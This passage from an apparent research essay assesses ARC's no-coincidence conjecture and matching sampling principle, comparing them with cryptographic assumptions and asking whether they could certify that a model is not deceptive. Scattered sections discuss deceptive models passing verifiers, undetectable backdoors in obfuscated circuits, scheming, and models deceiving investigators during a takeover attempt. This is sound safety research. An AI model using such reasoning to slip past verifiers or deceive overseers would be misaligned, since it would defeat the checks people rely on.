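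The theorem needs the converse, that if the model can cause a catastrophe, V rejects R for every choice of advice. The conjecture does not guarantee this. V only has to reject 99 percent of random circuits, so it can accept every circuit with the recognizable structure that the translation produces, including those built from dangerous models. A dangerous model that passed the test would therefore not violate the conjecture.

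Requiring V to reject every circuit that lacks P would complete the reduction, but this requirement is the 100 percent version of the conjecture, which is equivalent to NP = coNP. A weaker requirement, that V reject most of the dangerous models a given training procedure produces, would support the theorem for that procedure, but it would assume what the reduction was supposed to prove.

### Other attempts

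Nobody seems to have published a reduction that gets further than these. De Bona's *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* contains a genuine reduction and states its extra assumption, but it derives a stronger form of the no-coincidence conjecture from a weaker one and does not extend to trained models.

The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* connects ARC's technical problems to alignment in a diagram, where each arrow means that solving one problem should help solve another. The diagram is a research plan and doesn't prove that one solution follows from another.

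*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) proposes a way to estimate how often a language model's random sampling produces harmful outputs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out that most safety evaluations look for dangerous inputs and ignore this randomness. Their method might serve as the estimator in the theorem, but the theorem would still need a conjecture that a missed catastrophe would violate.

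One commenter asked ARC to show that its abstract conjecture implies the result it wants about neural networks, and sketched a version for transformers. In this version, the surprising property is that a transformer is good at predicting text from some random process. V must accept every transformer with this property, given suitable advice, and reject 99 percent of all transformers. This brings the conjecture closer to real models, but a deceptive model can predict the text as well as an honest one, so V would have to accept both.

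## How the explanation conjectures compare with cryptographic assumptions

A reduction to a conjecture is useful only if people have good reason to believe the conjecture and could find out if it were false. Cryptographers have long worried about this, because a valid security proof can start from a bad assumption.

### Two tests for an assumption

*On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (Naor, 2003) describes an imaginary cryptographer, Alice, who shows her colleague Bob a new signature scheme. She assumes that someone who has seen many valid signatures still cannot produce a new one. Bob worries that this is hardly different from assuming the scheme is secure.

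An assumption avoids this circularity if it is external, meaning it concerns fixed mathematical objects that anyone can study without the deployed system. In 2016, Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Tauman Kalai similarly asked for assumptions that have a simple form and do not depend on the schemes built on them. In the main form, one efficient program generates random problems, another checks the answers, and the assumption is that no efficient algorithm finds correct answers.

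The other test is whether an assumption is falsifiable. In Naor's version, a referee publishes a random challenge that anyone able to break the assumption could solve, and the referee can check a solution efficiently. Naor grades assumptions by how much work the referee must do. Let ε be the success rate that an attacker must exceed to break the assumption. For an efficiently falsifiable assumption, such as the hardness of factoring, the referee's work grows only with the number of digits in 1/ε. For a falsifiable one, such as the security of RSA, it may grow with 1/ε itself. For a somewhat falsifiable one, the referee may have to run the attacker's program. An example is the claim that a signature scheme withstands attackers who choose which messages to have signed.

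Even the factoring assumption needs a carefully designed test. Suppose an attacker can factor only two in a million of the numbers a signer might use. If ε is one in a million, this breaks the assumption, but the attacker would almost certainly fail on a single random challenge. Naor's referee therefore publishes a short random code that picks out a large pool of numbers and lets the attacker factor any one of them, so the referee has to check only one answer.

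Some assumptions get no grade. One is the knowledge-of-exponent assumption, which involves two publicly known numbers, g and h. Under this assumption, anyone who can output gᶻ and hᶻ, both reduced modulo a large prime, must know z. More exactly, for every program that outputs such pairs, a similarly fast program outputs the same pairs together with z. A critic trying to refute this can exhibit a program of the first kind, but a referee has no clear way to confirm that no program of the second kind exists. Naor traces the problem to the order of the quantifiers in the claim, "for every program there exists another".

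The explanation conjectures have the same order of quantifiers. For every circuit with property P, there is supposed to be suitable advice, and for every training algorithm, there is supposed to be an explaining algorithm. The table shows the results of applying both tests to these conjectures.

| Claim | Is it external? | Is it falsifiable in Naor's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring is hard | Yes. Anyone can study the numbers without a signature scheme. | Yes. A referee multiplies the factors. |
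| No-coincidence conjecture | Yes. It concerns reversible circuits, not trained models. | No. A critic has to show that every verifier fails. Half of it becomes testable once someone fixes a verifier. |
| Matching sampling principle (MSP) | Mostly. It covers all architectures, but "mechanistic" has no exact definition. | No. A referee can test one estimator, but another might succeed. |
| Hope behind mechanistic anomaly detection | No. It concerns the reasons for a particular model's outputs. | No. Nobody has defined when two outputs have the same reason. |

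The MSP does worse on externality when we use it to argue that a model is safe, because we then have to assume that a particular estimator and explaining algorithm are accurate for a particular training procedure. This is close to assuming that the developers' safety method works, so Bob could raise the same objection.

Naor thinks a security proof is interesting when it bases a claim that is hard to falsify on an assumption that is easy to falsify. A proof that a model is not deceptive would ideally do the same, but none of ARC's conjectures is easy to falsify.

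### A game against a fixed verifier

Nobody seems to have proposed a specific verifier V for the no-coincidence conjecture. If someone did, a game between a referee and an attacker could test the requirement that V reject 99 percent of random circuits. The referee could publish 10,000 random circuits, and the attacker would try to find advice that makes V accept them. The referee would check each answer by running V.

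If V meets the requirement, at most 1 percent of random circuits have any advice that V accepts, so we should expect at most about 100 such circuits in the batch. The chance that the batch contains 150 or more is less than 1 in 500,000. An attacker who returned accepted advice for 150 circuits would therefore have visibly broken V.

An attacker's failure is weaker evidence for V than for the factoring assumption, because there may be accepted advice that nobody can find. The factoring assumption is only about what attackers can find.

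The conjecture would become almost trivial if it allowed accepted advice to exist for random circuits and required only that no efficient algorithm find it for more than 1 percent of them. Take a one-way permutation f, which rearranges the strings of a given length and is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Let V read a string of that length from the circuit's description and accept π exactly when f(π) equals that string. Every circuit then has accepted advice, including every circuit with P. Finding that advice for random circuits means reversing f, so V would satisfy the relaxed conjecture even though the advice explains nothing.

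The other half of the conjecture, that V accepts every circuit with P given suitable advice, is hard to test as a game between an attacker and a referee, even for a fixed V. To break it, an attacker needs a circuit that has P but for which V accepts no advice, and the referee has to confirm both facts. A computer can check P by trying all of the roughly 4.3 billion relevant inputs when n = 16, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them when n = 50. Ruling out advice by trying every string is even harder, since there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits alone. An attacker might be able to prove both facts about a specially designed circuit, but if NP and coNP differ, short proofs will not always exist.

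Critics could also publish a circuit that they know has P and challenge V's supporters to find advice for it. Any advice the supporters found would be easy to check, but failing to find any would not prove that none exists.

Breaking the verifier V would not refute the conjecture, because its supporters could propose another verifier. Cryptographers can also replace a broken scheme, but a fast factoring algorithm would refute the assumption that factoring is hard, and no replacement scheme would change that.

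### Testing one estimator at a time

A referee can test a particular mechanistic estimator by drawing a random network, having the estimator compute the network's average output, and comparing the result with the average over a very large sample. Wu and colleagues tested their estimator this way, and ARC's public contest let anyone enter an estimator. An estimator that does worse than sampling on these networks has failed, but a better one might exist.

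These tests also don't cover the part of the MSP that concerns explanations. Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* that the problems in ARC's work on half-spaces, random formulas and permanents have no learned or worst-case parameters. These problems therefore have no learned structure for advice to describe, so success on them is not evidence that such advice exists.

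Neyman and colleagues describe a problem that would test advice for a network with one very wide hidden layer, where training adjusts only the second layer of weights. They approximate the network by a polynomial and put its coefficients into the advice. They believe an explaining algorithm could learn these coefficients during training, but the estimator still has to calculate an average from them, which involves an infinite sum. In 2025 they could approximate this sum by brute force when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, and were looking for a faster method for less extreme cases.

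Estimates of catastrophe rates are harder to check when catastrophes are rare, because sampling cannot verify a rate such as 10⁻¹⁸. Researchers could build test networks with known catastrophe rates, but nobody knows the true rate for an ordinary trained network.

The refutation of a stronger form of the MSP in December 2026 shows that some claims about all estimators can be settled. If a network's outputs have a variance of 1, a sampler's expected squared error is 1 after one run, 1/2 after two and 1/3 after three, and the sum of these errors grows without limit. The stronger conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always keeps this sum finite. Sampling does not, so the conjecture was not trivially true even without a definition of "mechanistic".

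Hilton and colleagues found estimators that meet the standard for several problems, such as estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. The counterexample showed that some problems have no such estimator, but it does not refute the MSP, which only requires an estimator to match sampling.

### Opposite directions

A hardness assumption is a claim that every efficient algorithm fails at a task, so one successful algorithm refutes it. ARC's conjectures are claims that some algorithm succeeds, so one algorithm, with a proof that it works, would establish them. Refuting them requires showing that every algorithm fails.

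Results that are good for cryptography tend to be bad for ARC. If indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and one-way functions exist, no efficient method can explain every circuit well enough to detect backdoors when given only the finished circuit. If P equaled NP, most modern cryptography would be insecure, but NP would also equal coNP and the no-coincidence conjecture would be true, provided that property P is as rare as ARC believes.

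These hardness results are mainly evidence against Christiano's bet that explanations are not much harder to find than the networks they explain. They are weaker evidence against his bet that explanations exist, because an obfuscated circuit can still have short advice. The backdoor theorem also does not cover a defender who watches training, as ARC plans to do.

Like ARC's conjectures, some cryptographic assumptions claim that an algorithm exists. The knowledge-of-exponent assumption, for example, claims that an algorithm can recover z. In 2014 Nir Bitansky and coauthors showed that if iO exists, some general assumptions of this type are false. An obfuscated program can produce the right output while hiding the secret it used, so an algorithm that receives only this program cannot extract the secret.

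The direction also affects what people gain if a conjecture is true. If factoring is hard, forgers cannot break Rabin's scheme, and the signer has nothing more to find. If the MSP is true, developers still have to find a particular estimator, as well as advice for each model they train, and a proof that these exist might not help anyone find them.

### What a clear refutation looks like

Two well-known hardness assumptions failed in October 2026. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook algorithm takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two of n points in a network, and the textbook algorithm takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had produced only slight improvements, leaving the exponents at 2 and 3. Theorists therefore assumed that no algorithm could lower these exponents,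 and used these assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard too.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses with algorithms whose exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995, respectively. Claude discovered the central algorithm and verified the main results in Lean.

Earlier reductions had shown that both problems could be solved by multiplying a tall, thin matrix by a short, wide one and using only a small share of the product's entries. The usual fast methods compute every entry. The new algorithm adapts Coppersmith's 1982 method to skip calculations that contribute only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar ideas with other multiplication methods, without success.

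The improvement is tiny: for a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1.6 percent smaller than n², and the new algorithm's enormous constant factors could make it impractical. Timing programs would not have shown that these hypotheses are false. The refutation is clear because it consists of an explicit algorithm and a proof of its running time, both of which anyone can check.

Other researchers could also build on it quickly. By November 17, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, had found a different algorithm that also beats n² for whole numbers. They extended it to finding k numbers that add up to zero, for every odd k, which refuted another hypothesis. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had been unable to extend their result beyond three numbers.

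Theorists had recorded exactly which results relied on the two hypotheses, so they could trace the consequences. Problems that reduce to 3SUM or shortest paths now have faster algorithms. Other problems had only a reduction from 3SUM or shortest paths, which had been the evidence that they were hard. For example, it is again an open question whether an algorithm can find three points on a line among n points in a plane in less than n² time. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a separate hypothesis about logical formulas, was unaffected.

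The episode also shows the risk of relying on a long record of failed attempts. The new algorithm is for a problem about finding triangles in graphs, which many theorists had considered one of the most reliably hard in their field. The factoring assumption relies on the same kind of record, though a slight improvement in an exponent would not break it.

No comparable discovery could refute the no-coincidence conjecture or the MSP. A new algorithm is more likely to support them, for example by serving as a verifier or an estimator.

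### Christiano's bet and outside scrutiny

In 2026, Christiano nevertheless described ARC's program as a specific and falsifiable bet, with a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months if it fails. This is falsifiability in the everyday sense, since ARC's researchers would conclude from their own lack of progress that the approach does not work, without needing a referee to confirm that no explanation exists.

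This has some merit, since the MSP gives ARC a standard that its estimators can fail to meet. In a reply to Matolcsi's essay *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, Christiano calls explaining purely computational systems a clean subproblem. If ARC fails there, it cannot excuse the failure by saying that the behavior was just a fact about the outside world that needs no explanation.

Researchers could also measure how fast the compute needed to explain a network grows with the compute used to train it. If every tenfold increase in training compute required a thirtyfold increase in compute for explaining, a network that took a million times as much compute to train would take 729 million times as much to explain. A steady trend like this would be strong evidence against the method being tested, and some evidence against Christiano's second bet. But measuring a trend requires a method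 that works on trained networks of several sizes, and ARC does not have one yet.

Christiano did not specify what result would count as failure, and ARC can reasonably revise a conjecture when one version fails, as it has done several times. ARC's 2022 forecast of significant progress on anomaly detection within six months is not encouraging, since that problem is still open. If ARC gave up after a year, that would be stronger evidence about its current methods than about whether explanations exist.

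The explanation conjectures have received little outside scrutiny. One researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) mentioned discussing the no-coincidence conjecture with a few professors of theoretical computer science. Most of the public debate about it was in an online comment thread and in De Bona's post. Dunbar and Aaronson's paper on wide networks is a rare academic contribution, but it proposes a new setting for the conjecture and does not test whether the conjecture is true. The most detailed criticism of ARC's program, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, is by Matolcsi, who used to work there. ARC's contest drew more people, but they worked on random networks.

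The counterexample to the stronger MSP came from a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI, and Christiano sits on OpenAI's board. This makes the scrutiny less independent, but a counterexample is equally valid whoever finds it. AI models could make up for some of the missing human attention if researchers gave them precise enough targets.

Naor notes that the grades don't account for how long people have tried to break an assumption, but that a good challenge lets people start trying. ARC could create one by publishing a candidate verifier, even one it expected to fail, and inviting people to find advice that makes the verifier accept random circuits.

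## What a proof or a refutation would establish for alignment

Proving or refuting the no-coincidence conjecture would have consequences for alignment that depend on the argument used, because the conjecture could be true or false for reasons that have little to do with explanations. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, give a reading of the two outcomes that is too simple for this reason. On their reading, if the conjecture is true and an accurate verifier exists, that would be evidence that rare behaviors leave detectable structure, which would make interpretability feasible. If it is false, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common, and we should expect some inside AI models.

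### If the conjecture is true

The best outcome for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) would be a verifier V that uses a circuit's structure. ARC compares such a V to a proof checker for heuristic arguments, and thinks that finding one would be a step toward a formal language for them. ARC expects that nobody can prove the conjecture from the standard axioms, so realistically this outcome would be a particular V that has withstood attempts to break it. To test whether V uses structure, one could apply the same advice to a different question. Advice that describes how a circuit works should also help to predict, say, how often inputs that end in n zeros give outputs that begin with n zeros. If the advice helps only with property P, it may not describe how the circuit works.

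V could also succeed with advice that explains nothing. Suppose every large circuit with P had an efficient description at least 20 bits shorter than its ordinary one. V could then accept every circuit with such a description. Few random circuits have one, so the conjecture would be true. But V would also accept large circuits made only of Toffoli gates, which are easy to describe and never have P, so its acceptance would show only that a circuit is not random. We already know that trained networks are not random, so a similar verifier for networks could not help distinguish an honest model from a deceptive one.

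A proof that NP = coNP would also make the conjecture true, provided that P is as rare as ARC believes. Few theorists expect such a proof, and it would have nothing to do with Gowers's intuition about coincidences. In theory, though, it would do more for safety than a verifier that detects structure, because every model that never triggers the catastrophe detector would have a polynomial-length proof that it never does. Larry Stockmeyer's 1983 work on approximate counting implies that there would also be short certificates, accurate to within a small margin, for claims about rates, such as the claim that a model triggers the detector on fewer than one input in a billion. Even at polynomial length, these certificates might be far too long to write down or too hard to find.

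ARC thinks that if the conjecture is true or false for an unsatisfying reason, it is more likely to be true. Even if it were proved, we would therefore have to examine the verifier before drawing conclusions about neural networks.

### If the conjecture is false

A refutation might rely on the choice of circuits. For example, if P turned out to be common among random reversible circuits, ARC would drop this version of the conjecture. That result would imply nothing about explanations, and ARC could look for a better setting. Dunbar and Aaronson propose one that uses random neural networks, where the surprising property is that no input from a given set produces an output whose numbers are all negative.

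More seriously, some circuits may have P because of real structure that has no short description. ARC says it would like to know if its conjecture is false, because it might then lose faith that neural networks are explainable and turn to a new line of research.

Mathematics may already contain a truth that has no simple explanation. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their columns. Mathematicians widely believe that one exists for every size that is a multiple of 4, and they know how to construct many of them. But if the pairs of rows were independent, we would expect only about 10⁻²³ such matrices of size 20 × 20, so their existence needs an explanation. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*, Matolcsi writes that ARC looked for a simple argument for the general conjecture and could not find one. ARC therefore has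 to believe that the Hadamard conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed. Matolcsi finds this an awkward belief to base an alignment plan on.

Even a refutation that involved real structure would not prove that neural networks are inexplicable. For each V, it would need only one unexplained circuit at each of infinitely many sizes. There are about 10^56,033 circuits with n = 20, so a refutation could be correct even if unexplained circuits were extraordinarily rare. Dunbar and Aaronson worry that these circuits are common, but showing that would need a separate argument.

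Trained networks are also a small and unusual class, limited to those that gradient descent can reach from a random start in a feasible number of steps. A refutation needs circuits that no efficient program is known to produce, because V could otherwise accept the program as advice. Training is an efficient program, so V could accept, for example, the short program and random seed that generate AlphaZero's weights. This might not work for a language model, whose training data can take up more space than its weights. In either case, the advice would do little for safety, since a deceptive model also comes from a training run.

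ARC would lose its general reason for expecting explanations to exist. It would need a reason specific to trained networks.

### From a proved conjecture to a safe model

If ARC did find a verifier that uses a circuit's structure, researchers would have to adapt it from reversible circuits to trained networks before they could use it to make a model safe. The main support for this step is Dunbar and Aaronson's theorem about which wide random networks have nearly independent outputs. The theorem provides a baseline against which a network's behavior could count as surprising, and Dunbar and Aaronson call it a first step. But it covers networks before training, and for most activation functions it requires the width to grow exponentially with the number of layers.

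Researchers would also have to replace P with low training loss, the property ARC actually wants to explain. Loss measures a network's errors, and it is far lower for a trained network than for a random one, so low loss is surprising in the right sense. But a verifier can estimate average loss by running the network on some pseudorandom inputs, much like the shortcut that spoiled ARC's first version of the conjecture. A similar conjecture about low loss could therefore be true even if no explanations existed. To prevent this, researchers would have to forbid sampling, as the matching sampling principle (MSP) does with its undefined word "mechanistic", and nothing proved about P would settle the resulting conjecture.

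The advice would have to be short enough to use, but the conjecture allows it to be any polynomial length. If the advice grew with the square of the network's size, a network with a trillion parameters would need advice a trillion times as long as the network itself. ARC suspects that advice roughly as long as the network is enough, but its argument again relies on the idea that outrageous coincidences do not happen.

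Someone would then have to find the advice. Neyman and colleagues acknowledge that just knowing an explanation exists is not very useful. ARC has argued that once we have a formal definition of an explanation and a verifier for it, finding explanations is a search problem with an objective that is easy to compute. Such problems can still be very hard, as factoring apparently is. The verifier V would also guide a search poorly, because it only accepts or rejects, while gradient descent needs a score that can improve gradually. Christiano gives less than even odds that finding explanations is tractable, and cryptography suggests that it is sometimes intractable, at least for someone who did not watch training.

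Even with the explanation, developers would have to decide whether the behavior it explains is bad. Matolcsi writes in another essay, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, that what counts as explaining a model well enough is always a little fuzzy. ARC therefore wants to judge explanations by whether they help detect anomalies and estimate how likely rare catastrophes are. The first task requires examples of good behavior that developers can trust, and the second requires a definition of catastrophe.

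If each of these five steps had a 70 percent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, the chance that all five would succeed would be about 17 percent. According to Matolcsi, people at ARC usually gave their ambitious plans a 10 to 20 percent chance of success, while Matolcsi put the chance at roughly zero.

Hilton has made a more modest case for the research. He thinks a formal framework for heuristic arguments that worked convincingly on neural networks would probably be useful for something, even if ARC's intended applications did not work out. Matolcsi asked for an application that would not depend on facts learned from real-world data. After discussing this with others, Hilton came up with only one, estimating how often a formally defined catastrophe occurs on a formally defined distribution of inputs, and he did not find it especially compelling.

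### If the matching sampling principle is true or false

A proof of the MSP would leave fewer steps to complete, because the MSP covers average outputs, including loss and catastrophe rates, and limits the advice to about the length of the network. The train-and-explain version also requires that an algorithm can find the advice.

However, the version that researchers have come closest to proving, the average-case MSP, covers only random instances. A bound on the average error over all possible networks barely limits the error on a particular trained one. For programs of 50 bits, a small enough average error limits the error on every program, but this limit soon becomes useless as the number of bits grows. If each of the 432 parameters in one of ARC's small test networks took 16 bits, there would be 2^6,912 possible networks, and the error on the test network could be 2^6,912 times the average.

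A proof for one kind of random network may not even extend to another. By late 2025, Neyman and colleagues could estimate the overlap of random half-spaces when all directions were equally likely, but had no general method for half-spaces drawn from other Gaussian distributions. They think solving the average case for an architecture that can carry out any computation could be a major step forward. That view depends on their idea that good advice compresses a structured network into one that an estimator can treat as random. Hilton acknowledges in the talk *Low probability estimation* that, on trained language models, white-box methods have so far performed worse than the best methods that search for inputs.

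Christiano has described a test case that is harder than toy networks but easier than a language model. It is NNUE, the neural network that the chess program Stockfish uses to evaluate positions. ARC would first need a mechanistic way to estimate how often White wins from a given position if both players move at random, and the estimate would have to be more accurate than playing out games. ARC could then try to explain why the network's evaluations agree with the results. Christiano thinks this might be halfway to explaining a language model. Matolcsi would be extremely surprised if ARC found a single method that explained several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks. This smaller success would give Matolcsi some hope for more realistic cases.

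A single architecture would refute the average-case MSP if no mechanistic estimator could match sampling on its random instances. That architecture might be contrived, and estimators might still do well on the networks that companies train. Developers would lose no existing tools, since the principle guarantees only the accuracy that sampling already provides. But ARC hopes to far outperform sampling on structured networks, and it would have to defend that hope separately for each architecture.

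A failure of the train-and-explain version would matter most if it involved gradient descent, and much less if it involved a training algorithm designed to hide what it was doing.

### The objection from stored knowledge

In the online discussion of the no-coincidence conjecture, one commenter asked whether ARC would be satisfied with the explanation that a network stores a compressed version of its training data and interpolates between the entries. The commenter granted that predicting text very well probably requires something like intelligence. But it requires far more knowledge than intelligence, and a model can predict much of the text from facts, grammar and vocabulary alone. An explanation of low loss would therefore mostly describe the knowledge stored in the model, and it could be correct without showing whether the model's many rules of thumb might interact dangerously.

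If planning accounted for 1 percent of the improvement in a model's loss, an explanation could cover 99 percent of it without mentioning planning. ARC replied that its explanations would indeed include learned facts, just as the network does, but admitted that it could not answer some of the questions this raises.

Christiano's later plan, which takes only simple facts about the data as given and explains everything else, gives a better answer. This would achieve nothing in some cases, such as when the data came from a function chosen at random, because no explanation would be shorter than a list of the function's values. But Christiano argues that a model has to do interesting internal work, such as planning and inference, before it can be misaligned. The results of that work depend on the model's own computation, so the explanation would have to derive them. This answers the objection only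 if ARC's explanations are complete, because an explanation that covered most of the loss could still leave out the dangerous part.

Another participant in the debate over Matolcsi's essay suggested that ARC could copy how training handles the problem. Gradient descent learns which facts to memorize and which to derive from a general rule, without anyone specifying how, and a search for explanations with a suitable objective might make the same choices. Matolcsi was not persuaded, because training seems to manage this by favoring simple models, and a simple model can still be a schemer. The search for explanations would have to explain scheming reliably, even when doing so neither simplified the explanation nor had any bearing on the model's performance.

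### Whether defining catastrophe comes first

The commenter who raised the problem of stored knowledge also thought that ARC was working on the wrong part of alignment, and that the harder part is recognizing catastrophic behavior and convincing other people that it is catastrophic. One example was young people who start to treat a chatbot as a mentor, and whose questionable ideas it validates when they need someone to push back. Anyone who talks to these users may notice the harm, but it would be hard to predict from a dataset.

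In 2026, a critic of Christiano's plans argued more generally that no analysis of the weights alone could establish alignment, because alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves and the circumstances. To judge whether an employee did what a manager wanted, for example, we need to know the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken and whether the employee could have asked. Even with a complete account of the computation, we would not know which of its details matter. The critic accepted that explanations could give strong assurance about narrower properties, such as whether a system had looked at data it should not have, or had taken an irreversible action without confirmation.

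The Alignment Research Center (ARC) agrees that it needs something to align a model to. In ARC's 2026 overview, Winer says this should be a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs or the resulting states of the world, even if it is too slow to run in practice. Winer considers this the most neglected part of ARC's program. The target Winer finds most plausible is an AI that keeps its user safe, helps the user learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to the user's future judgment. Training would have to reward the AI for making the world better by that judgment, without rewarding it for manipulating the judgment. Winer thinks it would be years before ARC could test methods for this.

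Christiano answers that an estimator can be useful without any concept of intent. Its estimate of a chess program's chance of winning would fall in games where the program was not trying to win, even though it would never report that the program was not trying. Similarly, developers could ask for the probability that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. This estimate should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over.

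This replaces a definition of human intent with a hypothetical investigation, which is much easier to specify. The approach fails if the model could deceive the investigators. Christiano suggests asking what people would find if they shut down all AI systems and investigated at the most incriminating moment, but concedes that this would not be foolproof. Matolcsi points out that if a trusted AI model carried out the investigation, ARC would also have to assume that this model would remain trustworthy through a very long process of reasoning and debate with copies of itself. Matolcsi recalls only a vague proposal for verifying that it would.
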